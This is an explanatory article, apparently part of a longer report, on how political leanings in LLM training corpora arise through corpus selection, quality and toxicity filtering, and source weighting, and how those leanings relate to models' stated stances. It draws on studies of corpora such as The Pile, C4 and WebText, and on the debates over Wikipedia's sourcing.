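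The paper calls this estimate classifier-free, but it includes only documents that the classifier had already marked as left- or right-leaning. The estimate replaces only the classifier's choice between left and right. The majorities are also large because 74 of the 94 outlets were on the left-leaning list. If every outlet had supplied the same number of documents, left-leaning outlets would have supplied 79%. The check therefore supports the direction of the imbalance but adds little evidence about its size, and it covers only news.

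*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), an independent study, found more mixed political leanings in another corpus, C4, a collection of web pages that Google used for several of its older models. Language models taking on different personas annotated the text on 15 political topics. The study found that the text leaned strongly progressive on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion rights but was relatively balanced on economic topics.

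### What each side writes about

Ceron and colleagues also grouped the left- and right-leaning documents by topic. Both sides covered many of the same topics, including the federal government, climate protection and relations with China. Left-leaning documents dealt more with the rights of racial and LGBTQ minorities, gender equality, affordable housing, renewable energy and how the media represent women and people of color. Right-leaning documents dealt more with markets, taxation, Christianity, gun laws, policing, net neutrality and legal questions about abortion. The differences varied between corpora, and in RefinedWeb and the preference data, the 20 most common topics were the same for both sides.

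A model learns about a subject mainly from the people who write about it. If supporters of gender equality write most of the documents on the subject, their arguments and vocabulary will be the most likely to appear in the model's answers, even if the corpus as a whole is balanced. The same process could produce a right-leaning answer on gun laws. A single ratio for the whole corpus cannot show such differences, so the researchers measured support and opposition issue by issue.

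### Comparing the text with the models' answers

Ceron and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini to decide whether each political document supported or opposed eight broad policies. They then calculated a stance score for each policy:

stance score = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)

A score of 1 means that every document with a clear position supports the policy, −1 means that every one opposes it, and 0 means an even split. In The Pile, 2,697 documents supported and 887 opposed a "liberal society", which covers civil rights, minority protections and gender equality. The score is the difference between these counts (1,810) divided by their sum (3,584), or about 0.51. The same calculation gives the other scores for The Pile.

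| Policy | Support | Oppose | Stance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 1,061 | 313 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society | 2,697 | 887 | 0.51 |
| Expanded social welfare | 971 | 447 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 792 | 559 | 0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 459 | 533 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | 1,140 | 1,568 | −0.16 |
| Liberal economic policy | 611 | 1,680 | −0.47 |
| Restrictive financial policy | 378 | 1,046 | −0.47 |

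Here "liberal economic policy" means free markets and deregulation, and "restrictive financial policy" means spending cuts and lower debt. The Pile leans left on all eight policies, but by very different amounts. Documents on migration are almost evenly divided, while those on environmental protection favour it by more than three to one. The Pile's clear opposition to free markets differs from the economic balance that *From Data to Model in Bias* found in C4. The two studies defined their topics and annotated the text differently, so the difference may not be caused by the corpora.

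GPT-5.4 mini's labels are imperfect too. When it labeled a document as taking a particular position, that label matched the researchers' own 78% of the time on average. Two human annotators agreed only moderately, and least often about spending cuts, so some documents have no obvious right label.

The study measured the models' stances with 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. One statement proposed free childcare for all parents at least three days a week, and agreeing with it counted as support for social welfare. The researchers put each statement to a model in 72 versions, including paraphrases and reversals, and collected 30 answers to each version. The resulting 2,160 answers per statement reduce the problem that answers in forced-choice tests can change with the wording.

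They then calculated the correlation between a model's eight scores and the eight for its training text. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets rise and fall together exactly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Model | Training text | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 |
| OLMo 3, base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 |
| OLMo 3 after SFT | SFT data | 0.96 |
| OLMo 3 after preference training | Preference data | 0.93 |
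| OLMo 3, final assistant | Preference data | 0.93 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 |

The average is 0.88, but five of the seven comparisons come from OLMo 3, so it reflects that model more than open models in general. Pythia's result was not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to its many unusable answers.

Even the high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each rests on only eight policies. Support counts as left-leaning for four of them and right-leaning for the other four. If a corpus leaned left by 0.3 on every policy and a model by 0.5, both would score above zero on the first four and below zero on the rest, so their correlation would be exactly 1. That would show that both lean left, but not that the model learned any particular opinion from the corpus.

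Different corpora also have similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the four pre-training corpora. Falcon's answers would therefore match Dolma 3 fairly well too, although Falcon's developers did not train it on that corpus. This suggests that different ways of selecting web text do little to change its overall political direction. It also means that researchers cannot tell from a high correlation which corpus shaped a model.

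Some details fit the idea that models follow their training text on individual issues, as well as sharing its overall lean. Most of the corpora and most of the models had their weakest stance on law and order. But Pythia leaned slightly towards restricting migration, while its training corpus, The Pile, leaned slightly against it. Base models also gave inconsistent answers, and *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed three other base models near the political centre.

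Ceron and colleagues state that their correlations don't establish cause. Bias in the scoring could also make the text and the models' answers look alike. If GPT-5.4 mini itself leans left, it may read ambiguous documents as left-leaning. The scores for the text would then resemble the answers of other left-leaning models even if the documents did not. Checks against human labels limit this problem but do not remove it.

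### A comparison with public opinion

A shared left-leaning tendency is less likely to explain the results of *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025), which used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. An earlier survey had asked between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans about each decision. For example, 77% of Republicans but only 29% of Democrats agreed with the Court's ruling that states could not ban religious gatherings during the pandemic.

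The researchers collected 30 answers per case from each of eight models. They also searched five open corpora for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly each document supported the Court's decision. For example, they found 206 documents about a lethal injection case in Dolma, an earlier version of OLMo's corpus.

Two versions of OLMo had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, their training corpus. Most models had no statistically significant correlation with the surveyed opinions of the public, Democrats or Republicans. If a general sympathy for the Democrats explained why the models matched the text, they should also have matched Democratic respondents. One model, Llama 3 70B, did. Its correlation was 0.48 with Democrats and 0.53 with a corpus similar to its own, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

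Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, which ChatGPT used at the time. Its opinions on these cases matched those in three of the open corpora, which draw on widely available web text, significantly better than they matched those of the surveyed groups of ordinary Americans. This is the most direct evidence here about an OpenAI model, but it does not show that OpenAI used any of those corpora.

BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, was an exception. It did not match any of the corpora, possibly because much of its training text was in other languages. T0 was another, matching only the public as a whole. Llama 3 70B's ratings of the documents were also rough, with a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings on a sample of 80. Llama 3 70B was also one of the eight models tested, so its opinions could have influenced both sides of the comparison.

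### What happens when the text changes

An experiment can test cause more directly by training copies of the same model on different text. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, did this with two older models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Facebook's RoBERTa, which learns by filling in missing words. They built six collections of about the same size, with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sets of both news articles and Reddit posts, and filtered out hate speech. They then continued pre-training a separate copy of each model on each collection and gave each copy the Political Compass Test.

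Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and right-leaning text moved them to the right. The largest change came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale. That scale runs from −10 to 10, and higher numbers are more conservative. Most changes were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on the social scale and 0.90 on the economic scale, and news moved it by 0.64 and 0.61.

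Because the copies started out identical, the different text must have caused the differences between them. But this does not show that they adopted the opinions in the text. Kamal and colleagues later found that neutral text can move these scores as much as political text. One Llama model changed 37% of its answers after training on film reviews and 44% after training on political news. When they trained it on ordinary conversations, 72% of the changes were to the right. A shift after political training is therefore weak evidence that a model adopted the text's opinions. Feng and colleagues' stronger evidence is that left- and right-leaning text generally moved the models in opposite directions.

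The training also affected tasks other than questionnaires. Feng's team turned four of the RoBERTa copies into classifiers for hate speech and misinformation. Copies trained on left-leaning text were better at recognising hate speech against Black and LGBTQ people, while those trained on right-leaning text tended to be better with hate speech against men and white people. The differences were often only one or two percentage points. On misinformation, the left-leaning copies were stricter with right-leaning media and more lenient with outlets such as CNN and the New York Times. The right-leaning copies did the opposite. A company that builds a moderation filter on a slanted model could therefore pass on the slant unintentionally.

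Later studies have reported that training text can shift newer models too. Training experiments in *From Data to Model in Bias* support the idea that bias in web text carries over into a model's answers. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that state-controlled media can influence models through their training data.

The amount of partisan text seems to matter less than one might expect. When Feng's team trained RoBERTa on more partisan text and for more rounds, its economic position stayed near the centre and its social position did not approach either extreme. They suggest that the original pre-training is hard to undo because it used far more text than they added. So the experiment can't show how far the models would have moved if the same imbalance had been in their corpora from the start. Testing that would require pre-training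 several large models from scratch on corpora that differ only in their politics.

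## How text is chosen and filtered before training

Developers discard most of the text they collect, so a corpus can have a slant that the web as a whole does not. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes how OpenAI built the corpus for GPT-3, the last of its models for which it published these details. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl and kept 570 gigabytes, or about 1%. It then added Wikipedia, two collections of books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended.

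A typical selection process has six steps. A crawler saves copies of web pages, and a language filter removes pages in unwanted languages. Other programs score the remaining pages for quality, remove toxic text and delete duplicates. Finally, the developers decide how often to use each source in training. The order varies, and some developers skip steps.

The crawl already favours some countries. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, a dataset Google built from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of a sample of its pages. India hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Hosting is a rough guide to where text was written, since an Indian newspaper may rent a server in Virginia. Publishers also affect which text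 is collected by blocking crawlers or licensing their work.

Language filters can widen the gap. C4 kept a page only if a classifier rated it at least 99% likely to be in English, while the threshold was 65% for RefinedWeb and 50% for Meta's first LLaMA model. An English page from Delhi with some Hindi in it might score 80%, which would be enough for the other two but not for C4. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested such filters on 10.3 million websites whose creators had described themselves, and found that the filters can remove English text from countries where English is not the main language, because they treat each page as being in only one language. A model may then learn about Indian politics largely from American and British writers.

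### How Reddit votes became a measure of quality

OpenAI's researchers considered much of Common Crawl unusable, and checking it by hand would have cost too much. For GPT-2, in 2019, they used Reddit links and votes to select pages instead. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes how they collected every page outside Reddit that was linked in a post with at least 3 karma, Reddit's score for votes from other users. They took this score as a sign that people had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny". The resulting dataset, WebText, came from 45 million links and contained about 8 million documents after cleaning. GPT-3 used an expanded version.

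Reddit's users were not representative of the public. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites figures for 2016, when 71% of users were male, 59% were between 18 and 29, 43% were liberal and 19% were conservative. WebText did not necessarily contain more than twice as many liberal pages as conservative ones, because people also share links about football and programming, and a post in a small conservative forum could easily reach 3 karma.

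OpenAI has not released WebText, so Gururangan and colleagues examined an open copy, OpenWebText. Its ten most common sites included the Guardian, the New York Times and HuffPost, but also the Daily Mail, a right-leaning British newspaper. Together the ten supplied only about 11% of the documents, so they are weak evidence of the politics of the rest.

WebText also influenced which Common Crawl pages GPT-3 learned from. OpenAI trained a classifier to tell WebText, Wikipedia and books from unfiltered web pages, using the words on each page. The classifier gave every Common Crawl page a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score meant a closer resemblance to the preferred sources. OpenAI then drew a random number for each page and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus the score. With the distribution it used, this works out as:

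probability of keeping a page = 1 ÷ (2 − score)⁹

OpenAI always kept pages with a score of 1. The probability of keeping a page was 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5, and 0.2% at 0. OpenAI kept a few low-scoring pages so that the corpus would include some text unlike its preferred sources.

### Whose writing the filter prefers

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description and used it to score 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 US high schools. School papers suited the purpose because they are all the same kind of publication, and the researchers could link each one to census data on its area.

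Articles from larger schools, and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas, scored higher, but each effect was modest. On a 100-point scale, the average score was 1 point higher where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher, or where home values were twice as high. All the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools.

In an additional analysis, the researchers included the Republican share of the county's 2016 vote. Scores fell as that share rose, and home values and rural location no longer had a significant effect. The researchers left this analysis out of their main results because they thought wealth and geography were a more plausible explanation of how students write than their parents' politics. That is a reasonable view of the cause, but the cause matters less for the make-up of a corpus, since the filter would remove more writing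 from Republican areas either way.

Even a small difference in score can matter under OpenAI's rule. The study estimates that a school in a county that voted 75% Republican would score 5.7 points lower than a similar school in a county that voted 25% Republican. If the scores were 0.50 and 0.557, GPT-3's filter would keep 2.6% of the first school's articles and 3.7% of the second's, about 1.4 times as many. This is only an illustration, because real scores vary widely within each school and most school articles have nothing to do with politics.

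The classifier's scores depended mainly on subject and style. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food, and pieces that used "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower. A news report about Nike's advertising campaign with the football player Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99, while a cheerful interview with a student about to graduate scored 0.001. The filter may therefore have increased the amount of political text in GPT-3's corpus without favouring either side.

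The filter did not favour reliable sources either. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in score between articles from news sites rated high and low for factual accuracy. One article claiming that Germany was starving unvaccinated people scored 0.93. A filter that favoured the views of the mainstream press should have rejected it, so a fringe site that imitates the style of a newspaper can evidently pass.

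Simple rules can also favour some subjects over others. Lucy and colleagues tested the rules Google's DeepMind wrote for its model Gopher, which check document length, repetition and the number of symbols, among other features. The rules removed 47% of pages from one group of fashion websites but only 19% of pages from legal ones. The developers probably wanted this, since many fashion pages consist of product names and pictures. But the researchers also found that classifiers trained on a preferred source, as GPT-3's was, tend to select by topic, which is a less obvious result of filtering for "quality".

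### Banned words and toxicity filters

C4's developers removed every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. Dodge and colleagues compared versions of C4 with and without this step and found that it removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, presumably because longer documents are more likely to contain a banned word.

In a sample of the removed documents, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law and politics. Mentions of sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than mentions of race or ethnicity. The researchers read 50 of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Of these, 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex relationships, including marriage.

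The list also removed 42% of the documents that a language model classified as African American English and 32% of those it classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those it classified as White-aligned English. The model was trained on tweets, so its labels for longer web pages are uncertain, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

The list removed discussions of gay rights and writing by minorities, but it also removed hostile text, because it includes anti-gay and racist slurs. Dodge and colleagues did not measure the political leaning of the removed text, so their work does not show whether the list moved C4 to the right. *From Data to Model in Bias* found that C4 leans strongly progressive on LGBTQ rights, so if the list did push the corpus to the right on that subject, the effect was too weak to reverse the lean.

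These findings about C4 and GPT-3's classifier are dated, because they concern methods from 2019 and 2020. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on pages that Common Crawl collected in August 2024. They searched the pages for the names of real people and recorded how often each filter would remove a sentence or page that mentioned one.

The word list from C4 removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. A classifier used for the open corpus Dolma removed less, 0.9% for women and 0.3% for men, but the relative gap was wider. The gaps arise partly because these filters target sexual content. Among the Western women whose mentions they removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor.

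A quality filter trained on OpenWebText had the opposite effect, removing 45% of the mentions of Western men and 33% of those of Western women. It also kept 69% of the sentences that other filters had flagged as toxic, a higher rate than the 55% it kept of all sentences in the test. A developer that wants to remove hate speech therefore needs a separate filter, and the choice of filter matters. A tool used for The Pile flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged.

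These percentages show that current filters still affect groups differently, and that two filters with the same stated purpose can remove different text. They do not measure political slant. Testing whether a filter treats political sides unequally would require matched political examples, which Stranisci and Hardmeier did not use.

It would also require knowing which filters OpenAI uses. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers now disclose less about filtering than they used to. They list GPT-4 among ten models whose reports mention no strategy for filtering harmful text before pre-training. But Lucy and colleagues cite OpenAI in 2023 as an example of a developer that removes explicit content, so OpenAI probably filtered GPT-4's corpus without explaining how.

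### Duplicates and sampling weights

OpenAI next removed documents that largely repeated others, which reduced GPT-3's data by about 10%. The method compares short numerical fingerprints instead of whole texts, so it can find near-copies as well as exact ones. If a hundred websites publish the same news agency report, the training data may include it only once or a few times. Removing duplicates therefore limits what a campaign gains by copying an article across many sites, but it has little effect on a hundred different articles that make the same argument.

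OpenAI then deliberately added repetition back. It trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens and chose what share would come from each source. The number of passes is the average number of times the model was trained on each document in that source.

| Source | Tokens available | Share of available tokens | Weight in training | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
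| WebText2 | 19 billion | 3.8% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2.4% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

Wikipedia made up 0.6% of the available tokens but 3% of the training mix, about five times its proportional share. The model was trained on the average Wikipedia article 3.4 times and the average Common Crawl page 0.44 times, a nearly eightfold difference.

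WebText2 matters more than Wikipedia for bias because it had seven times the weight in GPT-3's training mix. Reddit users directly selected the WebText2 pages, 22% of the mix, by voting. Their votes also helped to select the 60% that came from Common Crawl, through the quality classifier.

OpenAI says it gave more weight to sources it considered higher in quality, and accepted that the model might slightly over-learn the repeated text. Other developers made similar choices. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that Microsoft and Nvidia trained that model on 3.2 passes through Wikipedia and 3.6 through an open successor to WebText. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that DeepMind adjusted the weight of each source in Gopher's training data to get the best performance on later tasks. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a similar approach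 to choosing filters, in which the developers of a large public corpus trained trial models with different methods at each stage and compared the results.

Developers therefore seem to choose filters and weights mainly to make models more capable, but these choices can still favor one political side. If formal, factual writing improves test scores and one side produces more of it, a developer who looks only at the scores will select more of that side's text.

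### Filtering with an openly political aim

TildeOpen is a clear exception to this pattern. The Latvian company Tilde built the model for 34 European languages, including Russian. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) explain in *TildeOpen LLM* that they wanted to keep Russian state propaganda out of the training text because it spreads falsehoods on the web and from there into language models.

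They first removed websites using blocklists of domains that spread propaganda, and cited restrictions imposed by Latvia's media regulator, the National Electronic Mass Media Council. The remaining text still contained anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material. They then used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by the words they contained, and deleted the groups whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT topics. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

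The second step, deleting whole topics, is much blunter than blocking particular publishers because it removes every view on those topics. A Russian article against the invasion of Ukraine, or one in favour of gay rights, would disappear along with the propaganda if it used the same vocabulary. The model would then have to learn about these subjects mostly from text in other languages.

Supporters could answer that state control had already distorted the Russian web, so leaving it unfiltered would not have been neutral. Waight and colleagues found that state-controlled media can influence models through their training data, which supports this concern. It is unknown whether Tilde's filter changed the model's opinions. The five benchmarks the company used for the base model test grammar, reading comprehension, knowledge and reasoning. The case shows that developers can openly filter for political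 reasons, but it is not evidence that OpenAI does the same.

### Whether filtering creates the lean

The four pre-training corpora that Ceron and colleagues compared all lean left despite being filtered differently, which suggests that filtering is not the main cause of the slant. The more heavily filtered corpora do not lean further left, either. OLMo 3's developers filtered Dolmino 3 more heavily than Dolma 3, yet Dolmino 3 has a slightly smaller left-leaning majority. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which the researchers describe as the least curated of the four, have the largest left-leaning majorities. This is weak evidence that filtering reduces the lean, because there are only four corpora and they were built partly from different material, but it is better evidence that heavier filtering does not necessarily increase it.

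Curation appeared to affect how strongly the corpora lean on particular issues. Opposition to free-market policies is about twice as strong in The Pile and RefinedWeb as in OLMo's two corpora.

This comparison cannot rule out a bias that all the filters share, because it includes no unfiltered corpus. The Pile's developers used a classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit, and RefinedWeb's developers used rules similar to Gopher's. If both methods favoured left-leaning writing, both corpora would lean left, and comparing them would not show why.

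If a filter keeps left-leaning pages 1.4 times as often as right-leaning ones, it multiplies the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning pages by 1.4. An evenly divided web would become a corpus with 1.4 left-leaning pages for every right-leaning one, a lower ratio than any that Ceron and colleagues found. Several filters in a row could produce a larger imbalance if they all favored the same side.

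Filtering therefore better explains why corpora differ, and why they lack text from certain groups, than why they all lean the same way. That shared lean more likely comes from who publishes on the web and how much they write. Researchers could test this with C4, because Dodge and colleagues released it in three versions: before cleaning, cleaned without the word list, and in its final form. Counting the left- and right-leaning documents in each version would show how much of the lean existed before filtering.

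## Universities, Wikipedia and the news media as suppliers of text

The people and organisations that write the text may explain most of the lean in training corpora if filtering does not. David Rozado made this argument within days of ChatGPT's release; UnHerd (2022) dates his first post on the chatbot's politics to 5 December 2022. In Reason's *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?*, he expected news outlets, universities and social media to dominate a corpus gathered from the internet. He wrote that most professionals in these institutions lean left, and that it was "conceivable" that their politics influenced the text they produced. A model trained on that text could have absorbed the same bias.

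The argument depends on four claims: that the staff of these institutions lean left, that their politics show in what they write, that their writing makes up a large part of the training corpus, and that the model picks up their outlook from it. Researchers have measured the politics of American professors and journalists in some detail. The evidence on whether those politics show in their published work is mixed, and outsiders can count institutional text only in open corpora. Ceron and colleagues found that models' answers match their training text on broad policies. This fits the idea that models learn an outlook from text, but the result is not specific to text from these institutions.

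Rozado at first called this the most likely explanation. By March 2023, in *The Political Biases of ChatGPT*, he presented it as one of several, along with biased raters, biased instructions to those raters, and OpenAI's design decisions and filters. He told Kearns in *Q+A* that nobody outside OpenAI could know which was responsible.

His paper did not test the argument. It cited earlier research on the politics of professors and journalists, as well as news reports about the political donations of Twitter's employees. The donations are weak evidence because Twitter's users wrote the posts, although employees could influence which ones stayed online or reached many people.

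### Professors and academic writing

Mitchell Langbert's *Homogenous* (2018), one of the studies Rozado cited, looked up the voter registration of 8,688 professors at 51 leading US liberal arts colleges. About 60% were registered as Democrats or Republicans, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 10.4 to 1. The ratio varied greatly by field.

| Field | Registered Democrats per registered Republican |
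|---|---|
| Engineering | 1.6 |
| Economics | 5.5 |
| Political science | 8.2 |
| History | 17.4 |
| Sociology | 43.8 |
| English | 48.3 |

Liberal arts colleges are small and mainly teach undergraduates, so these ratios may not hold for the large universities that produce most research. The ratios also leave out the 40% of professors registered with neither party.

The fields with the most lopsided ratios supply little of the academic text in at least one open corpus. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2020) describes a corpus that drew about 17% of its text from biomedical articles and abstracts and 9% from preprints, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Philosophy papers made up only 0.4%, and the corpus had no separate collection for sociology or literature. A paper on a subject such as kidney disease is unlikely to reveal its author's opinion of the welfare state.

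Academics also write textbooks, newspaper columns and policy reports, which enter training data as books and web pages. Only about 5% of the pre-training documents that Ceron and colleagues examined leaned left or right, so a fairly small amount of political writing by academics could affect a model's answers.

The best evidence that researchers' politics can affect their results comes from an experiment on immigration. In *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, George Borjas and Nate Breznau (2024) analysed the work of 71 teams that were given the same data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The researchers had stated their views on immigration beforehand. Teams that favoured immigration tended to estimate a more positive effect on support than teams that opposed it, largely because they analysed the data differently. But researchers'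 views were not assigned at random, and the question allowed an unusually wide choice of methods.

For *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?*, Reinero and colleagues (2020) collected ratings of the political slant of 194 psychology papers whose findings other researchers had tried to reproduce. Left-leaning findings replicated about as often as right-leaning ones. This counts against the suspicion that psychologists accept weak results that suit their politics.

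Politics can influence which questions researchers study, even when their findings are reproducible. Campus Reform's *Research inconclusive on whether new chatbot is biased against conservatives* cites work by the National Association of Scholars and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt suggesting that the political lean of universities influences research from finance to psychology. Suppose a hundred psychologists study prejudice for every one who studies the benefits of religious tradition. A model trained on their papers would have far more to draw on when answering questions about prejudice than about those benefits, even if every paper were correct.

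### Wikipedia's rules and its choice of sources

Developers have often given Wikipedia extra weight in training, so it can influence a model more than its size suggests. Unpaid volunteers write it, and its neutrality policy requires them to represent fairly and in proportion the significant views published in reliable sources. If those sources mostly take one position, the article should mostly present that position rather than give both sides equal space.

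Wikipedia therefore tends to pass on the lean of whatever sources its editors consider reliable. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) reports that co-founder Jimmy Wales has defended weighing sources by reliability with the example that a peer-reviewed medical paper carries more weight than a claim in a tabloid. Critics object to how editors rate political news, though few would dispute Wales's example.

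Wikipedia editors keep a public list of ratings for sources that come up often. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Left-Wing Ideological Bias on Wikipedia* reproduces an October 2025 letter in which Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, complained about the list. The editors rated CNN and MSNBC generally reliable, but Fox News generally unreliable on politics and science. They gave the left-wing Southern Poverty Law Center a top rating and blacklisted the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

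Cruz's examples all suggest a bias against conservative outlets, but the list also rejects left-wing sites such as Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone, and it accepts the Wall Street Journal. If the low-rated outlets make more factual errors than the others, the ratings are fair even if most of those outlets are conservative; otherwise, the ratings are slanted.

Cruz addressed the letter to the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia. In *Ted Cruz doesn't seem to understand Wikipedia, lawyer for Wikimedia says*, the foundation's lawyer replied that volunteers write the articles and set the editorial policies, in discussions that anyone can read. The reply answers the charge that the foundation dictates content, but volunteers can share a slant without direction.

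### How far Wikipedia's articles lean

The economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu measured Wikipedia's slant with an index that Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro had developed for newspapers. The index scores a phrase by how often Democratic and Republican members of Congress use it. "Civil rights" and "trade deficit" count as Democratic language, while "illegal immigration" and "border security" count as Republican. In a sample of 28,382 articles on US politics from January 2011, older articles mostly leaned left and newer ones were closer to neutral. Revision did little to change an article's slant. The average moved mainly because people added new articles with different slants.

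Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, compared about 4,000 Wikipedia articles with the matching articles in the Encyclopædia Britannica, which experts write. Wikipedia leaned further towards the Democrats than Britannica did, especially on civil rights, corporations and government, but its articles on immigration leaned towards the Republicans. The gap between the two encyclopaedias narrowed as the Wikipedia articles went through more revisions.

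Wikipedia's articles were also longer than Britannica's, and the two hardly differed in bias per word. Bias per word matters more for training because a model learns from tokens. By this measure, replacing Wikipedia with the same amount of text from Britannica would have done little to reduce bias.

An article's subject can affect its score on a vocabulary index even when the article expresses no opinion. An article about the civil rights movement will contain the phrase "civil rights" whoever writes it. Comparing articles on the same subject reduces this problem, so the Britannica study, which does this, is the better of the two. However, its results are old, and Wikipedia has changed since then.

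Rozado (2024), in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, measured whether Wikipedia used 1,628 terms with political connotations, such as the names of US presidents and members of Congress, in a positive, neutral or negative way. According to the study's summary, reprinted in Hot Air's *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), articles tended to associate right-leaning public figures with anger and disgust and left-leaning ones with joy. Rozado found no difference in tone for members of the British parliament or for American think tanks.

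The events an article describes can make its tone negative even if the writer is neutral. An accurate account of a politician who resigned over a bribe will be more negative than an account of one who retired. If one party's politicians were involved in more scandals during the period, a neutral encyclopaedia would show a gap in tone between the parties. The study compares the tone of the articles but does not compare that tone with what the politicians did.

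The British result counts against the idea that Wikipedia's editors simply dislike the right, since the same English-language site covers both countries, but the result may be weak. The Signpost (2024), the Wikipedia community's newspaper, pointed out that the list of British politicians included members of 14 parties, so a left-right division fits them less well than it fits the US Congress.

Rozado also looked for a link to OpenAI by comparing the tone of the Wikipedia articles with OpenAI's word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what words mean. In City Journal, he called the resemblance in political bias slight and the evidence preliminary. Newspapers write about the same politicians, so these associations in the embeddings could have come from news text instead.

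Part of Wikipedia's apparent lean may come from a stricter attitude to fringe claims. *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (Sverrir Steinsson, 2023) traces how editors' interpretation of the neutrality policy changed while editors sympathetic to fringe ideas left. Articles became firmer in rejecting pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, which many Americans perceive as liberal. Steinsson credits the change with making Wikipedia more reliable. A critic could accept this account and still worry that the editors who left would have objected to slanted wording on other subjects.

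Disagreement among Wikipedia editors seems to improve articles. *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (Shi et al., 2019) found that articles edited by politically mixed groups tended to be of higher quality than those edited by groups of like-minded editors or moderates. Together with Greenstein and Zhu's finding on revisions, this suggests that the most slanted articles are probably those that few people edit. A training corpus includes these as well as the heavily edited ones.

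### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

Politicians criticized Wikipedia more in 2025, partly because of its role in AI. In April, members of Congress wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation about antisemitism and anti-Israel bias (Office of Rep. Wasserman Schultz, 2025). They called Wikipedia a key source for language models and cited a report by the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, on about 30 editors who had made more than 1.5 million edits over a decade. Wasserman Schultz is a Democrat, so the complaints did not come only from the right. In August, the House Oversight Committee (2025) asked the foundation for documents about editors who had broken its rules, and Cruz's letter followed in October.

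A dispute over one article shows how hard the neutrality policy is to apply. In November 2025, an interviewer asked Wales about the page "Gaza genocide", which stated as fact that Israel was committing genocide. Wales called it "one of the worst Wikipedia entries I've seen in a long time". He suggested that the page should note that governments, non-governmental organisations and legal bodies had described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected that description. Other editors told him to show his evidence. Wilmot reports that they were angry partly because they had already spent a lot of time weighing the sources, and Wales has no more say over an article than any other editor.

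Both sides of that dispute could appeal to the policy, because it requires proportion but cannot determine whose views to count. If scholars who study genocide count most, the page could state their conclusion directly, but if governments and courts count too, it should describe a disagreement.

Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger has argued for years that its articles favour left-wing and establishment views. In 2026, he proposed WikiProject Intellectual Diversity, a group of editors that would bring more viewpoints to the site. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'*, these would be mostly right-leaning. While editors were debating whether to approve the group, he shared a link to the debate with his 91,000 followers on X.

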